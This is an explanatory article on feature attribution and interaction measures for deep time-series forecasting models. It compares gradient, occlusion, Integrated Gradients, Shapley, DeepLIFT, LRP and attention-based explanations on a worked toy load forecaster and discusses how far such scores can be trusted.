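# Feature attribution and pairwise interaction measures for deep forecasting models, and how far to trust them

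## Forecasters, explanations and the questions an explanation can answer

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past values, often with the help of other measurements. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, and retailers use it to forecast sales. Many of them now use deep neural networks, which compute a forecast through so many intermediate steps that nobody can work out the reasons for it by looking at the model's parameters. Feature attribution methods try to explain a forecast by giving each input a number for its contribution. Second-order measures do something similar for pairs of inputs that act jointly. People interpret these numbers in several ways, some better supported than others.

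### What goes in and what comes out

A forecaster is a function that takes a table of recent data, called the window, and returns a list of predictions for the next H time steps. The window has T rows for the most recent time steps and M columns for the recorded series. *KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit for such models, gives the example of predicting the temperature six hours from now using hourly temperature and wind speed over the last three hours. Here T is 3 and M is 2, so the window has six input cells, each holding the value of one series at one time step. The lag of a cell is its age in time steps when the model makes the forecast. The horizon of a prediction is how many time steps ahead it lies, which is six here.

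Realistic windows are much bigger. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 hours of 14 weather series, or 336 input cells, to predict air temperature over the following 24 hours. Each predicted hour depends on the cells differently, so a full set of attributions for one window contains 8,064 numbers.

Any column other than the target series is a covariate. Some covariates are known only for the past, while others are also available for the future because the calendar fixes them or somebody has already forecast them. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, predict the load of a German grid operator a day ahead from past load, temperature, solar irradiance and a flag for Sundays and public holidays. Adding the three covariates cut the mean absolute error of one model, Chronos-2, from 214.0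 to 156.2 megawatts. The weather inputs were reconstructions of the actual weather, which makes the result look better than it would with weather forecasts. Covariates seem to help more when their future values are available. *t0* (2026), the technical report on another forecaster, measures skill as the percentage by which a model cuts the error of a naive forecast. Covariates increased skill by 6.3 points on tasks that supply their future values and by 2.7 points on tasks that supply only their past values.

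### Four kinds of model

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* as a deliberately simple alternative to more elaborate forecasters. It splits the input window into a trend, which is a moving average, and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each and adds the results. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of past values, with the same weights for every window. The published version forecasts each series from its own past alone, so covariates have no effect on it. Zhao and colleagues use a variant that also reads the other series.

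A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent model that processes the window one time step at a time, updating an internal state at each step.

A transformer compares all positions in the window and forms weighted averages of them. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) compare it with the vector autoregression, the standard linear model of econometrics, in which each lag has a fixed coefficient. The transformer also sums over lags, but it recomputes the weights from each window, so the same fitted model can weight the lags differently in a seasonal stretch and a trending one. It therefore has no fixed table of lag coefficients, which is much of the reason for wanting attributions. Attention weights highlight inputs but don't show whether each one raised or lowered the forecast, so Hertel and colleagues don't use them as a substitute.

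A time-series foundation model is usually a transformer trained once on a large collection of series. Users apply it to a new series by supplying that series' history as input, without changing the model's parameters. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) counted six such models that accept both past and future covariates, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3.0.

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues' linear models, including DLinear, beat the best transformer of the time, in most cases by 20 to 50%, but that ranking is now out of date. On GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark whose results Chen and Wang collected in July 2026, DLinear's error was 0.846 times that of a naive seasonal forecast, and Chronos-2's was 0.485 times. DLinear is still useful for checking attribution methods, because we can work out exactly what it computes and compare the attributions with a known answer.

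### Attributions, baselines and interactions

An attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to one output. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) describes the task for a shop as splitting a single sales forecast into the contributions of the item's usual level, its recent trend and an active promotion.

An input's contribution to a forecast is always measured against a baseline, which is the value or distribution of values that stands for the input's absence. For example, saying that a heat wave added 300 megawatts to a forecast means comparing that forecast with the one for some other weather. Zhao and colleagues replace an absent cell with the average of its series in the training data. Hertel and colleagues withhold the input from the model, which is possible with foundation models, and when no inputs are left they use the mean load of the preceding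 48 weeks as Chronos-2's forecast. Both choices are valid, but they make different comparisons, so the same forecast can receive different attributions under each.

Two inputs interact in a forecaster when the effect of one on the forecast depends on the value of the other. For example, hot weather may raise demand more on a working day, when offices run their cooling, than on a Sunday. Interaction is easy to confuse with correlation, which is a property of the data rather than the model. Temperature and the day of the week are practically uncorrelated, but a forecaster may still contain an interaction between them. A forecaster that averages the readings of two thermometers on the same roof contains no interaction between them, even though the readings are almost perfectly correlated.

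### One forecast or a year of them

A local explanation covers one forecast, while a global explanation combines many local ones, usually by averaging the absolute values of their attributions. Hertel and colleagues produced both for a year of daily forecasts, and the two give rather different impressions. The global explanation could make holidays seem unimportant, since past load accounts for 89% of Chronos-2's total attribution and the holiday flag for 4.5%.

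The local explanations correct that. The flag lowered the forecast on 1 May, a public holiday, and raised it on 2 May, offsetting the effect of the previous day's low load. Absolute values discard those opposite signs, and averaging over mostly ordinary days dilutes an input that matters on only a few days. Local explanations also help account for individual errors, which a yearly average would not do. On 7 January, the first working day after an extended holiday period, the previous day's low load pulled the forecast down and Chronos-2 underestimated demand.

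### Three questions

People consult a ranking of inputs to learn at least three different things.

- **Computation:** what did the fitted function do with the inputs it received, compared with the baseline? The model alone is enough to answer this.
- **Response:** how would the output change if an input changed? Here too the model is enough, since one can edit the input and run it again. But the answer concerns inputs that did not occur, and a score from one window need not predict it.
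- **Cause:** what drives the series in the world? The model alone cannot settle this, however well one understands it.

Cracker sales show that the three can differ. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) tested six models on weekly sales records from the supermarket chain Dominick's. Chronos-2 forecast snack cracker sales best, with errors amounting to 36.8% of units sold. The researchers then raised prices by 10% in the models' input and checked whether the forecasts rose or fell. Chronos-2 predicted lower sales in 83% of cases and higher sales in the rest.

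In one of the cases where the model predicted higher sales, if the crackers had been selling at their usual price and that price is the baseline, then price contributed nothing to the computation of the original forecast, because it did not differ from the baseline. The model still responds to a higher price by raising its forecast. In reality, a higher price causes shoppers to buy fewer crackers. These three statements are consistent, but only the last is useful for setting prices.

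Good forecasts are no protection, and Hong and colleagues give a linear example of why. Let q be units sold, p the price and ξ the strength of demand, which the records omit. Suppose the shop discounts more deeply when demand is strong:

log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

Here β is the true effect of price, δ (zero or more) measures how far prices follow demand, and ε and ν are noise. A model fitted to such data learns the slope

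β − δ · Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

because low prices coincided with strong demand, and part of demand's effect ends up in the coefficient on price. If β is −1.8 and the subtracted term comes to 0.5, the forecast falls by 2.3% for each 1% on the price, while actual sales would fall by 1.8%. For forecasting, −2.3 is the better number! More data from the same shop only estimate it more precisely. This particular bias exaggerates the fall in sales and cannot turn it into a rise, so the wrong-way predictions for crackers need some other explanation, perhaps prices that went up in strong weeks, or a price response that the model never picked up.

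Forecasting models can misjudge the effect of an input even when no demand goes unrecorded. Ashok and colleagues built forecasting tasks from simulators of power grids, data centres, road traffic and water networks, and imposed covariate effects of known size, so no hidden variable confounds the results. Across the models they tried, skill ranged from 48 to 85% when the future covariates repeated values from the history, and from −7 to 50% when they went beyond those values. A model's response to a changed input is therefore least reliable as a guide to the system when nobody has made that change before.

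### Why neighbouring lags are hard to tell apart

Most series resemble their own recent past. The autocorrelation of a series at lag k is its correlation with itself k steps earlier. For hourly load, it is high at lag 1, because demand seldom jumps, and high again at lag 24, because demand at a given hour is similar from one day to the next. A forecast that repeats the last value can therefore be hard to beat. On exchange rates, Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value for the next 96 days gave a mean squared error of 0.081, against 0.148 for the best of five transformers.

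Strong autocorrelation means that neighbouring lags carry nearly the same information. If the correlation between one hour's load and the next is 0.95, a linear prediction of one from the other accounts for 0.95², or about 90%, of the variance, so the second value adds little for a model that already has the first.

Training can therefore put the weight on either value or split it between them. One forecaster might multiply the last hour's load by 0.6 and ignore the hour before, while another might multiply each of the two loads by 0.3. If the last hour's load is 10.0 and the hour before's is 9.9, they forecast 6.00 and 5.97. The two forecasters would be hard to tell apart by accuracy, but the first depends on one cell and the second depends equally on two. The same ambiguity arises between different series that move together, as *ConceptTS* (2026) points out.

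A clean test of an attribution method needs data without autocorrelation. Zhao and colleagues generated artificial series whose values were independent from one step to the next, so the signal appeared only at the lags where they planted it. Their method located it to within one lag. On real data, most of their lag profiles were nearly flat. Autocorrelation is a plausible reason, but a flat profile could also mean that the model uses the whole window.

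### A running example

Load forecasting supplies a toy model small enough to work through by hand:

f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5cd

| Input | Meaning | Value | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | load in the last hour | 2 | 0 |
| b | load a day ago | 1 | 0 |
| c | temperature deviation | 2 | 0 |
| d | working-day flag (1 on a working day, 0 otherwise) | 1 | 0 |

The forecast is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 2.5. With every input at its baseline, the forecast is 0, so a method that shares out the whole difference has 2.5 units to distribute. Loads are scaled so that zero is the average, which means the baseline represents ordinary conditions for a, b and c. For d, it represents a day off, which is no more neutral than a working day.

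The product cd is the interaction. Each extra unit of temperature deviation adds 0.5 to the forecast on a working day, but on a day off the forecast is 1.5 at any temperature. Temperature and the flag together contribute 1.0 to the forecast, and the formula does not determine how to divide that between them.

The weight of 0.6 on last hour's load describes how the forecaster behaves, and the grid may behave differently. In *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*, Huston, Wallace and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a demand-reduction scheme in Ontario that turned up the thermostats of air-conditioned homes for three hours at a time in the summer of 2024. Households were randomly assigned to take part or serve as controls. Load fell by 0.590 kilowatts per thermostat during these events, but in the first hour afterwards it was 0.173 kilowatts higher than it would otherwise have been.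 Given the reduced load as input, f would have produced a lower forecast for that hour.

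## How attribution methods score single inputs

The toy load forecaster, f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5cd, is small enough to score by hand with every common attribution method. The methods mostly agree on the two loads, a and b, but differ on the temperature deviation c and the working-day flag d, which enter the forecast only as a product. In the formulas below, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and n is the number of inputs.

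### Gradients

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the forecast changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Software computes the gradient for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. In the toy model, the gradient is 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b, 0.5d = 0.5 for c and 0.5c = 1.0 for d, so d, the working-day flag, ranks first.

These gradients are rates of change, so they depend on the units of the inputs. If the temperature deviation were recorded in tenths, c would be 20 instead of 2 and its gradient would fall to 0.05, although every forecast would stay the same. A rate of change is also an odd measure for the working-day flag, which can only be on or off.

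Multiplying the gradient by the input turns the rate into an amount:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. The scores are now 1.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 3.5, but the forecast is only 2.5 above the baseline. Setting either c or d to zero removes their whole product, so each gets the full 1.0 and the product is counted twice.

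A second problem is that a gradient describes the model only very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Cooling load might level off like this once every air conditioner in town is running. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. The score can also be too large, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) show in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. If the output is max(0, x − 10), the gradient times the input jumps from 0 at x = 9.9 to 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1.

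### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline, runs the model again and records the difference:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

This takes one extra run per input, or 336 for the weather window of Zhao and colleagues. In the toy model the scores are again 1.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, because f is linear in each input when the others are fixed, and the baseline is zero. In general the two methods differ. For example, occlusion still gives x its full score of 1 in the flat response above.

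Occlusion does badly when two inputs can stand in for each other. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network whose output rises with x₁ + x₂ and levels off at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, even though removing both would take the output to 0. Neighbouring lags of a load series can often stand in for each other in this way, so scores that add up to too little are a practical concern for forecasters. Occlusion scores can also add up to too much, as when the output is the product of two inputs and removing either one takes it to 0.

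### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. In the toy model, the inputs at fraction α are 2α, α, 2α and α.

- For a, the gradient is 0.6 all the way, so the score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For b it is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.
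- For c, the gradient is 0.5 times the current value of d, or 0.5α. Its average is 0.25, and the score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.
- For d, the gradient is 0.5 times the current value of c, or α. Its average is 0.5, and the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The total is 2.5, as it should be.

The integral is not this simple for a deep network, so one approximates it by adding up gradients at m points along the line. The published formula puts the points at the end of each interval. With m = 4, this gives c and d 0.625 each and a total of 2.75, which is 10% too high. With m = 20, the total is 2.55. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation model built on LSTMs. They advise checking the total against f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ too much. This check is worthwhile and takes little extra computation. Putting the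 points in the middle of the intervals also helps, and in the toy model a single midpoint gives the exact answer.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a model, imagine starting from the baseline and switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each switch changes the forecast by some amount. The Shapley value of an input is the average of its amounts over all possible orders. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, write it as

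φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · [ f(x_S∪{i}) − f(x_S) ]

where S runs over all subsets of the other inputs, and x_S is the input with everything outside S at its baseline. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Switching c on adds 1.0 if d is already on and nothing otherwise. Four of the eight subsets of {a, b, d} contain d. Their weights are 2/24 for {d}, 2/24 for {a, d}, 2/24 for {b, d} and 6/24 for {a, b, d}, which add up to one half, so c gets 0.5. By the same reasoning, d gets 0.5. a gets 1.2 and b gets 0.3, because each adds that amount whatever order the inputs are switched on.

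The toy model has 16 subsets, but a window of 336 cells has 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, which is too many to compute the sum exactly. The usual alternative is to average the scores over random orders of the inputs. Each order needs one model run per input, so 100 orders for 336 cells take 33,600 runs. In any single order, c scores either 0 or 1.0 with equal probability, so its estimate after 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05. The scores add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′) even after one order, so an exact total is not evidence that the sample of orders was large enough.

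SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and the software through which most people encounter them. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values. SHAP usually draws many baselines from the training data instead of using a single one, and averages the scores over them.

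### Passing contributions back through the network

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards from the output, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed it. This takes only a pass or two through the network but requires a rule for every kind of layer.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, works like this:

1. Run the network on the baseline and record every activation, then do the same for the input.
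2. Give each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of difference from the baseline. In a linear layer it is the weight. For an activation function g with a single input z, it is (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′).
3. Multiply the multipliers along each route from an input to the output, add up the routes, and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

In the flat example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the quantity 1 − x goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, and the activation goes from 1 to 0. The activation's change divided by the change in 1 − x is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x, which changes by 2, scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score, but DeepLIFT computes it in one step instead of many.

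Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the two methods agree closely on most of the image and text models they tried, but not on an LSTM, because an LSTM multiplies activations together and the rules above cover only weighted sums and functions of one input. Passing the ordinary gradient through the product in the toy model gives c and d 1.0 each, and the total is again 3.5. This matters for forecasting because transformers multiply activations too. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of Deep Learning Model for Time Series Forecasting*, applied DeepLIFT to a model that predicts flashover, the moment when everything in a burning room ignites, and the toolkit of Theunissen and colleagues offers it alongside LSTM and transformer models. Anyone who uses DeepLIFT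 on an LSTM or transformer should check the total of its scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began with image classifiers, in Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. It starts with the output itself, calls that amount relevance, and hands it down in proportion to what each unit put in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

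Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and ε is a small number with the same sign as the sum, which keeps the denominator away from zero. Constant terms in the network also receive a share, which is not passed on to the inputs. In the toy model, the output of 2.5 splits into 1.2 for a, 0.3 for b and 1.0 for the product.

The product of a signal and a gate needs its own rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. One reason is that gates control the flow of information without being information themselves. The other is that an LSTM gate is never exactly zero, so only the signal can bring the product to zero, and an expansion around the nearest zero assigns everything to the signal. In *Evaluating Recurrent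 Neural Network Explanations* (2019), this rule did consistently better than the alternatives on LSTMs that classify the sentiment of text. *Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (2019) uses it to split an LSTM's stock return forecast among the input factors.

If a holiday flag affects an LSTM only by closing a gate, this rule gives the flag zero relevance, even though it may change the forecast a great deal. In the toy model, treating d as the gate gives c 1.0 and d 0, and treating c as the gate does the reverse. The argument about zeros gives no reason to prefer either choice, because both c and d can be zero. AttnLRP, a later variant for transformers, gives each factor of a product half the relevance, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Under that rule, c and d would get 0.5 each.

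### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is **complete** if, for every model, input and baseline,

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average forecast over that distribution replaces f(x′).

A method is **linear** if combining two models combines their attributions in the same way. For any numbers p and q,

φᵢ(p·f₁ + q·f₂) = p·φᵢ(f₁) + q·φᵢ(f₂)

If an attribution method is linear, a utility that averages the forecasts of two models can average their attributions as well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses "linear" for a weaker property, which applies only to models that are sums of one-input functions, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ). For these models, the attribution of input j must equal the one it would get from fⱼ alone. The first property implies the second for any method that gives zero to inputs the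 model ignores.

| Method | a | b | c | d | Total | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| Occlusion | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
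| DeepLIFT, ordinary gradient at the product | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Only without products | Depends on wiring |
| LRP, d as the gate | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | Only in special cases | Depends on wiring |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the forecast f(x) rather than its difference from the baseline forecast, f(x) − f(x′). Its scores therefore sum to that difference only when f(x′) is zero and neither the bias terms nor the stabilizer ε absorb any relevance.

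Because DeepLIFT's scores depend on wiring, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. The product cd equals ((c + d)² − (c − d)²)/4, so a network could compute it with squaring units, without multiplying c by d. DeepLIFT can handle a square because it has only one input. The multipliers are 9/3 = 3 for (c + d)² and 1/1 = 1 for (c − d)², so c gets 0.5 × (3 × 2 − 1 × 2)/4 = 0.5, and d also gets 0.5. When the product was wired in directly, c and d each got 1.0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this difference a serious defect, and they are right if the question is what function the network computes. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function, and so does SHAP, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes.

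Completeness constrains only the total of the attributions, not how it is split among the inputs. Moving from the baseline to the input by raising c first and then d gives all of the 1.0 to d, and the opposite order gives all of it to c. Both splits are complete, as is any split in between, such as 0.5 each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even completeness and linearity together guarantee very little about how the model would respond to a change.

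### Why correct calculations give different rankings

The gradient ranks the flag first, while every other method in the table ranks last hour's load first. Ancona and colleagues explain this kind of reversal with a model of capital in ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Somebody deciding where to put the next dollar should use the gradients, which favor the second investment. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, and they differ even though the model has no interaction between the inputs.

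The methods disagree over c and d for another reason. Removing either input alone lowers the toy forecast by 1.0, and so does removing both. One score per input can't match all three effects, because scores of 1.0 each would add up to 2.0. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that scores from the gradient-based methods and occlusion match the effect of removing each possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Occlusion matches the two individual effects but not the joint one. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give scores that add up to the joint effect, so they can't match both individual effects.

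Deng and colleagues break a forecast into effects that belong to one input and effects that belong to a group, and show that fourteen methods differ in how they divide the group effects. Occlusion gives the whole effect to every member of the group, and the Shapley value gives each member an equal share. Integrated Gradients divides the effect in proportion to each input's exponent, so its agreement with the Shapley value in the toy model is something of a coincidence. If the interaction were 0.25c²d, it would still add 1.0 to the forecast and the Shapley value would still give c and d 0.5 each, but Integrated Gradients would give two thirds to c and one third to d.

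Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. Suppose a sales forecast equals the smaller of demand and stock, with demand at 3, stock at 1 and both baselines at zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole forecast to stock, because raising demand alone would not increase sales at any point on the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each half. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided answer misleading, because sales would be zero without demand, and they devised a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference somewhat subjective. That seems right, since a manager asking what limited sales would want all the credit to go to stock, while one asking what made sales possible would want it split.

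### Moving the baseline

For a linear model, all the complete methods reduce to the formula that Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) give in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where βᵢ is the coefficient of input i. Moving the baseline shifts the score and can reverse its sign. In the toy model, last hour's load contributes 0.6 × (2 − 0) = 1.2 compared with average load. Compared with a busy hour when the load was 3, it contributes 0.6 × (2 − 3) = −0.6.

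With an interaction, the baseline of one input also changes the score of the other. These are the scores from Integrated Gradients, and the Shapley values are the same:

| Baseline for c and d | Score of c | Score of d |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature, day off (c = 0, d = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average temperature, working day (c = 0, d = 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Warm day off (c = 1, d = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
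| Average temperature, random day of the week (c = 0, d = 1 on five days in seven) | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The model, the input and the product's contribution of 1.0 are the same in every row, but the flag's share ranges from zero to three quarters. Reporting that the working-day flag contributed 0.5 is therefore not really informative without the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the output is near zero, such as a black image. Forecasting has no obvious counterpart. A window of zero load would represent a blackout, and after the usual rescaling, zero represents the average, which also carries signal. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by deciding what to measure differences against, which works better for forecasting. An operator who wants to know why today's forecast is higher than last Tuesday's can use last Tuesday's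 window as the baseline. To find out why the forecast is unusual for July, the operator can average over July windows.

### From local scores to a global ranking

Written as a formula, the usual global score is

global scoreᵢ = average over windows of |φᵢ|

For a linear model, this score equals |βᵢ| times the input's average distance from its baseline. An input can therefore rank high because the model is sensitive to it or because it varies a lot, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. The ranking therefore also depends on the choice of windows. For the same model, temperature deviations may rank highest in a summer of heat waves but lower in a mild spring.

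Averaging absolute values stops opposite effects from cancelling, but losing the signs can hide an interaction. Suppose every day is a working day and c alternates between 2 and −2. With the zero baseline, the flag scores 0.5 on the hot days and −0.5 on the cool ones, so its average score is 0 and its average absolute score is 0.5. Neither average shows that the flag raises the forecast in hot weather and lowers it in cool weather, but a scatter plot of the flag's score against temperature would.

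When one score has to cover several input cells, the order of summing and taking absolute values also matters. Suppose a forecasting model gives one hour's load a weight of 1.0 and the previous hour's load a weight of −0.8, and the loads are 10 and 9.9. With a zero baseline, the two cells score 10 and −7.92. Summing them first gives the load series a score of 2.08, while taking absolute values first gives 17.92. Relative to a covariate with only one cell, past load would look about nine times as important with the second order as with the first. Papers do not always include this detail.

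### Attention and variable-selection weights

Some forecasters produce a ranking of their inputs as a by-product. The weights in a transformer's attention layer are positive and add up to 1, and each multiplies a vector computed from its position in the window. Lim and colleagues' Temporal Fusion Transformer also has variable-selection weights. At each time step, it gives every input series a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. Averaging the variable-selection weights over a test set ranks the series, and averaging the attention weights ranks the lags.

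There is a decent case for using attention weights. They are part of the model's actual computation, whereas an analyst works out an attribution afterwards. They require no baseline, artificial inputs or extra computation. A position with a weight of zero in a layer contributes nothing to that layer's weighted sum.

However, a position's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so the position with the largest weight may not contribute the most. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5.

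The more serious objection is that layers mix their inputs, so after the first layer a position no longer holds information from its own hour alone. Take a window of two hours and two attention layers. In the first layer, the earlier hour attends only to itself, while the later hour puts a weight of 0.9 on the earlier one and 0.1 on itself. In the second layer, the forecast puts 0.2 on the earlier position and 0.8 on the later one. The earlier hour's total share is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, but someone looking only at the second layer would conclude that the later hour dominates.

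Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing by multiplying the weights of successive layers together, as in the calculation above. It also has to allow for skip connections, which carry each position's content past the attention layer unchanged, and it usually assumes that half of the content takes that route. That assumption isn't derived from the trained network, yet it changes the earlier hour's share in the example from 0.92 to about 0.51. Rollout also ignores the size of the values and gives the same weights whichever output is being explained. Arras and colleagues left it out of their 2025 comparison because earlier studies of language models had found it inferior to methods that decompose the output. That result may not carry over to forecasters, but the reasons for it probably do.

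The objection is weaker for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which limits the mixing by design. The model selects variables at the start, when each vector still belongs to a single series, so the objection mostly does not apply to its variable-selection weights. It applies more to the attention weights. The model has only one attention layer, but an LSTM processes the window before that layer, so each position already carries a summary of earlier steps. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point about LSTMs with attention, where an input can also reach the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

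Even the variable-selection weights can miss part of a series' effect. The model computes them from all the series together, so one series can affect the forecast by changing another's weight. Suppose temperature has a weight of 0.9 on working days and 0.1 on days off, and the flag gets the rest. If the values being weighted are 2 for temperature and 0 for the flag, the weighted sum is 1.8 on a working day and 0.2 on a day off. The flag causes the whole difference, but its own weight on a working day is only 0.1, so a ranking by weight would put it last.

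## Attribution across past time steps and future horizons

A ranking of input series doesn't show how old the influential values were or which predicted hours they affected. Attribution methods can show both if they score smaller pieces of the input window and treat each predicted step separately, but this takes longer to compute and produces many more numbers to interpret.

### What one score per series hides

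In the toy forecaster, last hour's load and the load a day ago are two cells of the same series. They contribute 1.2 and 0.3, so the series scores 1.5 in total. A forecaster with a weight of 0.15 on last hour's load and 1.2 on the load a day ago would also give the series a score of 1.5. But if load jumped by one unit in the last hour, the toy forecaster would raise its forecast by 0.6 and the other by only 0.15.

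A feature's effect can also vary across the hours being forecast. In Hertel and colleagues' test year, solar irradiance on 20 August was lower than the day before, and Chronos-2 raised its forecast around midday, when customers' own solar panels would cover less of their demand. Irradiance made no difference at night, so a single score for the day would average the midday effect with hours that had none.

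ShapTime, an earlier Shapley method for forecasting models, scores each stretch of the past by its effect on the mean of the forecast, so opposite effects at different horizons can cancel out. A stretch that lowers the morning forecast by 100 megawatts and raises the evening forecast by the same amount would score zero.

### Series, windows, groups and cells

A Shapley calculation needs a list of players, the units it switches on and off. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) ran the calculation separately with features, time steps and single cells as the players. The model was a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers from a sequence of events, so it is a classifier rather than a forecaster. In the sequences the network flagged, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and the oldest 90% of the sequence mattered so little that the researchers could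 drop it. Among the features, the client's age ranked notably high, and the network turned out to raise more false alarms for older clients.

WindowSHAP treats each block of adjacent time steps as one player in the Shapley calculation. Dividing a 24-hour window into four blocks leaves only 2⁴ = 16 subsets, so exact Shapley values are easy to compute. But if a block covers every series, its score cannot show which series mattered.

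Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, argue that single cells are too small a unit. In their view, the evidence behind a prediction is often several variables changing together over an interval, and cell scores scatter it. Their method builds larger players in three steps:

1. Measure the statistical dependence between every two variables in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster the variables into groups.
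2. For each group, find the times in the window at which its distribution shifts, and cut the window there.
3. Treat each group over each segment as one player, and estimate Shapley values from random orders, with training means for absent players.

In one test, on electricity transformer readings, this reduced 896 cells to about 24 players. In another, a model predicted the next day's return on the S&P 500. Before the index fell by 3.63% on 29 April 2022, the largest contribution to the prediction was −0.009, from two moving averages over the last seven days.

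Kim and Park want to keep interacting variables together, but they group variables by their dependence in the data, which can differ from their interaction in the model. The two thermometers on the same roof would share a group, although the forecaster that averages them has no interaction between them. Temperature and the working-day flag would probably end up in different groups, although the toy forecaster multiplies them.

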